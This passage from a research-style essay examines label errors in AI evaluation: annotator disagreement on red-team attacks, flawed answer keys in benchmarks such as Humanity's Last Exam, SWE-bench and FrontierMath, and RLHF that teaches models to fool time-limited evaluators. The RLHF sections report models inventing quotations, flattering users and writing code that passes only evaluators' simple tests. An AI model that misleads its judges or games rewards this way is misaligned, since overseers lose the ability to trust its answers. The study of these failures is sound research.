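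Agreement rose when Ganguli and colleagues left out the attacker's rating. Attackers know what they were trying to get from the model, so they may see success in an answer that an outsider finds harmless, or be disappointed by one that an outsider finds shocking. Reviewers saw fewer than 3% of the attempts, so the attacker's rating is the only human judgment of the rest. The training labels also came from attackers, who saw two responses at each turn and chose the more harmful one. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attempts, so the data mostly reflect the standards of a small group.

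The raters could not judge some answers. The harm from instructions for making a weapon or a drug depends partly on whether they would work, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their raters had the expertise to tell. Answers that appeared to reveal someone's personal details were also hard to judge. Some of the addresses turned out not to be real, and other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to check. More votes from the same raters would not have helped, because the conversation did not contain the information they needed.

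Ganguli and colleagues also used an automated judge, a model trained on the attackers' choices between pairs of responses. Its scores generally correlated with the attackers' ratings. But according to the automated judge, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The automated judge's scores were biased in favor of these models, because the developers had trained them to score well with it. The attackers' ratings are noisy, but nobody had trained the models to please these particular raters. A developer who used only one of the two judges would not have known that the result for model size depended on that choice.

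### What a written policy leaves open

Annotators still disagree when they have a detailed policy to apply. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a Google model break a particular rule of a content policy. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the conversations in their own fields.

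Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that can be read much like kappa, was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 when Weidinger and colleagues reduced the ratings to broken or not broken. If annotators called about 45% of conversations broken, an alpha of 0.47 would mean that any two of them would disagree, on average, on roughly a quarter of conversations.

In their explanations, some annotators said that a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule, while others said that fiction was exempt. When a model resisted at first but produced something harmful later, some blamed the attacker for tricking it. Annotators also disagreed about whether a model promotes hate if it merely accepts a hateful premise. The policy doesn't settle these questions, just as the GAHD guidelines didn't settle which migrants they protected. Until someone fills these gaps, neither answer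 is a label error, and attackers who look for a model's weak points will keep producing such conversations.

When two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third annotator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reason. Weidinger and colleagues found that these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of simply siding with one annotator. But this rule missed some disagreements about whether the model had failed. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart, so no arbitrator saw conversations with those two ratings.

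Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate only attacks, and STAR contains only adversarial conversations, so neither shows how much of the disagreement comes from adversarial selection. People might disagree nearly as much about harm in ordinary conversations on the same subjects. The injury project is more useful because the same kind of annotator applied one definition to both adversarial and ordinary inputs, even if its adversarial figures are uncertain.

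### Disagreement that reflects different values

Some annotators disagree because they have different views of what is harmful, not because anyone misread the conversation. Weidinger and colleagues tested this on attacks aimed at groups defined by race and gender. They tried to give these conversations to annotators from the targeted group, who supplied 62% of the annotations.

| Rule | Annotators from the targeted group: "broken" | Other annotators: "broken" | p-value |
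|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The difference is clear only for hate speech. The bottom row is less reliable. Other annotators can't have called 39% broken overall if they called 41% broken under each rule, and the paper's text gives 30% for the same figure. The two sets of annotators also may not have rated the same conversations, which could explain part of the gap.

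The nine-point gap probably understates how differently people judged. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Other annotators seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. These differences partly cancel out in an average but lead to opposite labels on individual conversations. A developer who replaced one group of annotators with the other would change which conversations counted as failures, as well as how many.

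Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, designed a more direct test by having every rater label the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. They recruited 123 raters in the United States across age and ethnic groups. After removing 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, they had 104 ratings per conversation. A companion set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings, from raters in the United States and India.

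Which group agrees most in these data depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The two measures can differ for the same reason that percentage agreement and kappa did for the veterinary examiners. The groups were also small, with 13 to 25 raters each.

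Aroyo and colleagues argue that a dataset should keep the whole distribution of ratings rather than reduce it to one correct label. The case for this depends on what annotators have to decide. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human answers, includes a question based on the 990 conversations. It asks whether people "perceive" the last response to be unsafe for any reason, such as violence, bias or misinformation. Two people can perceive the same response differently and both answer correctly. In STAR, annotators judged whether a model broke a given rule, and an annotator can be wrong about that if the rule covers the case.

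A chatbot's response can be easy to judge even when the user was trying to provoke it. In-house experts rated more than 40% of the 350 conversations benign. The rest were split evenly between debatable, moderate and extreme harm, so roughly a fifth of the total were debatable. In the example *SimBench* reproduces, the chatbot only tells someone that they don't have to talk to it.

Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues, and that is too few to settle a debatable case. If 60% of a population considers a response unsafe, a random panel of three will call it safe by majority vote 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. The label then depends heavily on who is on the panel, even if every member reads the conversation carefully.

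## Expert answer keys for questions that models fail

A question in chemistry or mathematics usually has one right answer, whereas people may never agree on whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. But the writer of one of the hardest questions may be among the very few people who can answer it, so benchmark builders have specialists write the questions and the answer key, and other specialists review both. Auditors who rechecked several of these benchmarks found flaws in roughly a sixth to two fifths of the questions.

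### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions that academics wrote to be too hard for existing models. When a specialist entered a question and its answer, several leading language models tried it first. A question that needed a written answer passed only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model succeeded, since that model might have guessed. Writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Specialists then reviewed these in two rounds. The writers of the best questions shared a $500,000 prize pool.

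Like any screen that selects questions models fail, this one lets through easy questions whose answer key is wrong. The reviewers were supposed to catch these. But they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

About 19% of the attempts passed. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and nearly all of those passed, then by the identity for screens, about 27% of the 13,000 questions would have had a wrong key before review. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows the error rate among the attempts, and some attempts were probably rewrites of the same question.

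### Estimates of its error rate

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Using AI analysis and human review, it found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers (95% confidence interval 25% to 33%). A contradicted answer may still be correct, since published papers can be mistaken or disagree with one another. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

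The benchmark's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported a rate of 18% in a revised version of their paper. When they counted a question as disputed if even one expert objected, the rate rose to 25%, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from the counting rule. It isn't obvious which rule is better, because a lone objector may have overlooked a paper that supports the key or may be the only reviewer who knows of one that refutes it. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

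*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts at the Chinese company Alibaba considered both the outside experts' judgments and the models' attempts, and accepted 668 questions as released. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the questions that looked fixable, and models suggested others. The in-house experts decided the final version of 1,143 questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

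Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged. This figure makes the benchmark look worse than it is, because some revisions affected only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring. The share of questions whose scoring changed can be calculated from the models' results on the text-only questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
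|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the others stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation for the six other models that Zhai and colleagues list gives 24% to 29%. These estimates are close to FutureHouse's figure, but they cover all subjects and include badly worded questions as well as wrong answers.

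The models also did better on the corrected questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole, by a wide margin in Grok's case. This may be because the screen admitted a question with a correct key only if it was too hard for the models of 2024, whereas a question with a wrong key could be much easier. But the experts had seen models' answers when they revised the keys, so the scores could also be higher because some corrections moved a key towards the answers models tend to give.

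Wrong keys also made models look more overconfident than they were, because confident, correct answers were scored as errors. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the correction.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the algorithm's theoretical rate. An engineer who has run the test on real hardware could defend the original answer, so this looks more like a contested question than a label error.

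The experts could reach a decision more often in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that did not pass as released, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers undecided. They had limited repairs to subjects in which others could reproduce the answer, so the 689 uncertain questions partly reflect what this team could check, and some may have correct keys.

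### Coding tasks with unfair tests

A correct answer can also lose marks because of how a benchmark grades it. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the simplest case, a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because the answer key has "4". Coding benchmarks have a more serious version of this problem. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and has to change the code to fix the bug. The answer key is a set of tests that the project's programmers wrote alongside their own fix. The model's code has to pass all of these tests, which the model cannot see.

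OpenAI knew some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair, and in 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of them, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

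In 49 of the tasks, the tests passed only fixes written in a particular way. One of these tasks was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests load a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a code change that solved three separate problems with a mathematical function. The description covers only one of the problems, and models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

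The original review therefore let through at least 82 flawed tasks out of 500, even though three experts reviewed each task. One likely reason is that a reviewer who can see the official fix can easily overlook how much of it someone would have to guess from the description alone.

Models sometimes pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only that the task description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes. It passed the flawed tests because its training data included the official fix, much as image classifiers repeat wrong labels that they were trained on.

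OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but retracted the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgements, calling 200 tasks broken, or 27% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and called 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

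The engineers formed their own opinion first but could then read the AI analysis, so the two reviews are not fully independent. Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit provides little evidence of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

Models had already solved 80.3% of these tasks, but they could have solved at most 70% if the 30% that were broken had been impossible. They must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, but the engineers named this as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. That is probably too few to explain all the passes on broken tasks, so models may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the task didn't state.

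### FrontierMath before and after AI-assisted review

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, a rate it compared to those of other major benchmarks.

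That estimate turned out to be far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but waited for a full human review before changing any scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version appeared in June and addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Models' scores rose, but their rankings stayed similar.

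The final share is higher than the share the AI-assisted review flagged in May, so human reviewers did not simply dismiss those flags. They may have found more errors, or corrected some that were not fatal.

The earlier reviewers found surprisingly few mistakes, given that they were also experts and were looking for them. Few of them probably solved the problems from scratch, since that could take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead will tend to follow its reasoning, including any plausible mistake. A model can attempt the same problem many times without seeing the solution, and if it keeps arriving at a different answer, a mathematician knows to recheck that problem.

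### MMLU questions on which twelve models reject the key

MMLU is an older benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and current models answer most of the questions correctly. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts re-annotate thousands of the questions and estimated that about 6.5% contain an error. That figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys.

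In a December 2026 preprint, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to look for wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remained unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

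One question asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

The expert review by Gema and colleagues had already corrected 34 of the 63 keys, and Yue and Vance established the other 29 errors, so these cases were not decided by model output alone.

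The confirmed errors make up 91% of the 69 disputes, the same share that the disagreement formula gives for a model that errs on 0.1% of inputs when 1% of the labels are wrong. The exact match is a coincidence, because the formula describes a single model on a yes/no task, and at least 2.1% of these keys were wrong (the 85 that Gema and colleagues had corrected plus the 29 new ones). The comparison is still reasonable, because all twelve models had to agree, and they are rarely all wrong together. Even if the key was right on all six unresolved questions, the models jointly rejected a correct key only about once in 900 questions.

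When all the models choose the same answer and it differs from the key, that is a reliable sign that the key is wrong, but many wrong keys don't produce this pattern. It occurred for only 34 of the 85 keys that experts had already corrected, so relying on it alone would have missed 60% of the known errors. On the other 51 questions, at least one model chose the keyed answer or the models split between other options. Some models may have memorised MMLU's mistakes, since the benchmark has been public for years.

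### Questions that models fail and questions that are merely hard

High error rates in expert benchmarks are not enough to show that selecting for model failure collects wrong keys, because benchmarks built without that selection have high error rates too. Epoch AI's mathematicians judged the difficulty of FrontierMath's problems themselves, and SWE-Bench Pro took its tasks from the history of software projects. Both have about as many flaws as Humanity's Last Exam, or more. Experts who write questions at the limit of their ability make many mistakes even without a failure screen. The screen probably added to the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, but how much is unknown, because nobody has published an audit of the questions it rejected, which models had answered correctly.

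Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve answered 1,448 correctly and all twelve missed 107. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the key's. An AI judge rated the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. It did so for far fewer of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed.

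| Benchmark | Flawed in the comparison group | Flawed among questions that models failed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | At least 2.1% of all 5,406 | At least 91% of the 69 on which twelve models jointly rejected the key |
| Four medical benchmarks | 13% of the 445 on which leading models disagreed | 61% of the 107 that all twelve models missed |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16% of all 500 | 59% of the 138 that o3 did not consistently solve |

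The MMLU result is the clearest case of selection, and the gap is far too wide to be explained by errors that the experts missed. In the medical benchmarks, the comparison group also contains questions that some leading models got wrong, so the gap between failed questions and ordinary ones may be even wider. The coding result is weaker evidence than it appears because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If 59% of those were also flawed, flaws would be no more common among the tasks o3 failed than among the rest. That seems unlikely after the first review, but the audit does not rule it out.

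As with the corrected image labels, fixing the answer keys barely changed the models' ranking. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues list ranked in the same order before and after correction, apart from two that had been tied. Removing all 125 doubtful questions also left the ranking in *From Small to Large* unchanged. The 107 questions that every model missed could not have affected that ranking, because they lower every score by the same amount.

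### When models agree against an expert

Most of these audits used models to find suspicious questions, which works only if the models don't make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested this with three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about pictures. On 134 questions, every usable answer was the same and differed from the key. The researchers call these only candidates for label errors, because when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. When the answers were shuffled so that they no longer belonged to the same question, the figure was 26% to 27%.

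This comparison probably overstates how often the models shared a mistake, because any answer that differs from the key counts as wrong. When the key itself is wrong, two models that both gave the right answer count as sharing an error. Only a human check of the 134 questions could distinguish these cases from real shared mistakes.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the first, all seven model runs gave the same answer, which differed from the key, and independent evidence showed that the key was probably wrong. The second question was ambiguous. The third listed one of its wrong options twice, an error that doesn't necessarily make the key wrong.

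The audits also differ in what happened after a model flagged a problem. For FrontierMath, human reviewers checked the flagged problems, so a mistake that models shared would not have changed the key unless a mathematician made it too. For the medical benchmarks, the 61% is an AI model's own judgment on questions where other AI models had mostly given the same answer. If that model has the same gaps in medical knowledge as the others, it will mark correct keys as wrong, and the true share of bad keys is lower than 61%.

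## When inputs are optimised against the human judge

A failure screen can collect only the wrong labels already in its pool. Training a model to win human approval can produce new labelling errors, because it favours whatever answers the labellers approve of. Such training finds wrong answers that count as successes, whereas a screen collects right answers that count as failures. The human judge is the target here, while the contractors who rewrote injury stories confused human readers only as a side effect.

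### How a wrong answer gains from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chat models. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).
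4. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Suppose one answer is right but plain, the other is wrong but includes a confident quotation, and people who can't check the quotation choose the wrong answer 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a model that originally gave the two answers equally often will end up giving the wrong one about 98% of the time, even though people chose it only 60% of the time.

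In real comparisons, people reward qualities other than accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from Anthropic in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which participants preferred and trusted assistants that validated them. It also covers a study in which models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks.

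The reward model also makes mistakes of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. Developers can notice such faults by reading the answers, but they are less likely to notice a fault the reward model learned from people, because they may share that fault.

### Picking the highest of many noisy ratings

Selection can inflate ratings without any training. Suppose a judge rates several answers of equal quality, with normally distributed errors. The top-rated answer scores above the average only because of rating error, and the gap tends to grow with the number of answers.

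| Number of answers | Average amount by which the top rating exceeds true quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 points |
| 10 | 1.54 points |
| 100 | 2.51 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 points |

If the answers' quality and the rating error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-rated of 100 answers has a rating about 3.5 points above average but is only about 1.8 points better than average. Choosing it is still sensible, though half of its lead in the ratings comes from error.

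*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that publishing only the best of several scores can inflate a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of the best one's lead would have been real.

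Adding judges reduces only some of this error. With nine independent judges per answer, the highest of 100 ratings would be too high by 0.84 points instead of 2.51. But if all nine give an extra half point for a confident tone, averaging does not remove it. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons similarly averages out individual slips and keeps the preferences that judges share. Optimisation can then exploit those preferences, and another judge who shares them is unlikely to catch the resulting errors.

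### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

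Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
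|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct after training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a different mix of questions.

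With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They also seem to have rejected more correct answers. Approval rose by 6 points and the error rate by almost 16, so if correctness stayed about the same, the share of answers that were both correct and accepted must have fallen by about 5 points.

One question was about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers' funds would increase, and backed it with an invented quotation full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed and mentioned the statistics as a reason. In one programming problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program was easier to follow and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

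Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The harm therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

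### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later re-examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. Both had only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens (pieces of words) of a passage, while the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough to determine the answer. Before and after training, the model was right about half of the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

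Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. They examined the programming task less closely. Its training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

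Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since human judges with little time can't check a long text either. That is true of much paid labelling, but the original paper didn't mention it, and few developers would hide the text from the model that has to answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence about the evaluators, who did have the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after training rewarded arguments that sounded right.

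### Optimising for changes of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, optimised replies against people more directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion on a political issue. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With two open-weight models, selecting replies this way moved opinions 2.32 points further on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, it moved opinions only 0.63 points further on average.

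The loss of accuracy looks like a by-product. Selected replies contained more factual claims, and persuasion rose with the number of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Participants seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, much of which they could not have checked in a conversation of about nine minutes.

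Optimisation doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training on persuasive examples increased attitude change, but further training on preferences produced no measurable additional increase. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear gain from persuasive examples but a gain from selecting replies. The two experiments used different models and methods, so they don't show which step matters in general.

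### Images altered to fool classifiers

Experiments on images test whether inputs optimised only against models can also mislead people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would, for example, mistake a cat for a dog. The changes, up to 32 levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, were visible but left the animal recognisable. Each of 38 people saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, and chose between two classes.

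An alteration could cause mistakes simply by making the picture worse. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but made it almost harmless to classifiers. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate on the altered images than on these controls. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the class the alteration aimed at more often than chance.

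In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from the same 38 people and estimated that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95% confidence interval). They then ran new experiments with no time limit and smaller alterations. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like a named class, such as a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. In one experiment with changes of at most 2 levels, they picked the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that had not been used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time.

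These effects are real but far too small to explain the label errors in ordinary datasets. Participants rarely misclassified a single altered image when they could look at it properly, even with changes of 16 levels. The effects also do not appear with every kind of adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. But all of these searches used networks in place of people, so the results set no upper limit on the effect of a search guided by human responses.

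As classifiers become more robust, attacks on them may again change what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that is unusually hard to fool. When changes of at most 8 levels did fool it, they "not infrequently" also altered what people saw. This is an informal observation rather than the result of a human study. Standard robustness tests are built on the assumption that changes this small never affect the right label, so they count every such case as a model failure.

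### Whether more time or better judges would help

One objection is that the evaluators were rushed. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, but they had three minutes and used all of it. The reference answers came from three to five readers without a time limit, so careful reading can settle these questions. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits or more skilled judges, but more time would very probably have helped in the reading task.

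For images, the evidence is less clear. Elsayed and colleagues thought that their alterations generally didn't fool people with unlimited viewing time. In a later version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of altered images and 8.9% of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that these large alterations may have hidden parts of the picture, which looking longer wouldn't reveal.

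Better tools help if they check something that the training reward did not. The programming evaluators could run code, but they wrote the kind of simple tests that training had rewarded programs for passing. The benchmark's own tests, about 34 per problem, exposed the errors. If developers trained models to pass those tests instead, the remaining wrong programs would be the ones that those tests also miss.

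The most important factor is whether the judge used during training can check the answers. Wrong answers became much less convincing when training rewarded correctness, and accuracy rose when the reward model and the trained model both had the full passage. But checking answers takes a lot of time. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 judgements, which would take about 430 hours at three minutes each and more than 2,100 hours at fifteen.

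Experts miss errors too, as FrontierMath's reviewers did in problems that nobody had optimised to persuade them. Critiques or debates between models may help a judge find such errors. Where no practical check can establish the right answer, a rise in judges' approval could mean that training has improved the answers or only the arguments for them.

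## What wrong labels do to adversarial training

A few wrong labels do little harm in a large training set if every input counts equally. But developers usually have far fewer adversarial inputs than ordinary ones, and they may repeat the adversarial ones during training to give them more influence. Suppose 1% of the labels on 100,000 ordinary inputs are wrong, along with 15% of the labels on 5,000 adversarial inputs, and the developer uses each adversarial input five times. The model then trains on 1,000 wrong labels from ordinary inputs and 3,750 from adversarial ones.

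| | Inputs | Wrong labels | Repetitions | Training weight | Weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1% | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial | 5,000 | 15% | 5 | 25,000 | 3,750 |

The adversarial inputs make up 20% of the total training weight but account for 79% of the training weight on wrong labels. If they were not repeated, these shares would be 5% and 43%.

Even so, only 3.8% of the total weight is on wrong labels. If the errors are scattered, a model can still learn the right rule from the correctly labelled majority. The danger is greater when the errors are concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose the ordinary data contain 200 correctly labelled stories in which somebody faints, and the adversarial data contain 50 such stories with the wrong label. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by four to one, but after the repetition there are 250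 wrong labels and 200 correct ones.

Standard training also gives wrong labels more influence relative to correct ones as a model improves. With the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*), training raises the model's raw score for each input's recorded label, and the gradient on that score has size 1 − *p*(*y* | *x*). If a model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on every input in a yes/no task, the gradient has size 0.01 for a correct label and 0.99 for a wrong one. If 1% of the labels are wrong, they account for half of the total when these sizes are added up.

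Some methods go further and train more on high-loss inputs. If the developer in this example weighted each input by its loss, wrong labels would account for 99.8% of the force. This calculation leaves out hard inputs with correct labels, which also have a high loss and are the reason for using such methods. But the developer can't distinguish them from mislabeled or contested inputs by loss alone.

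### How boosting concentrates on wrong labels

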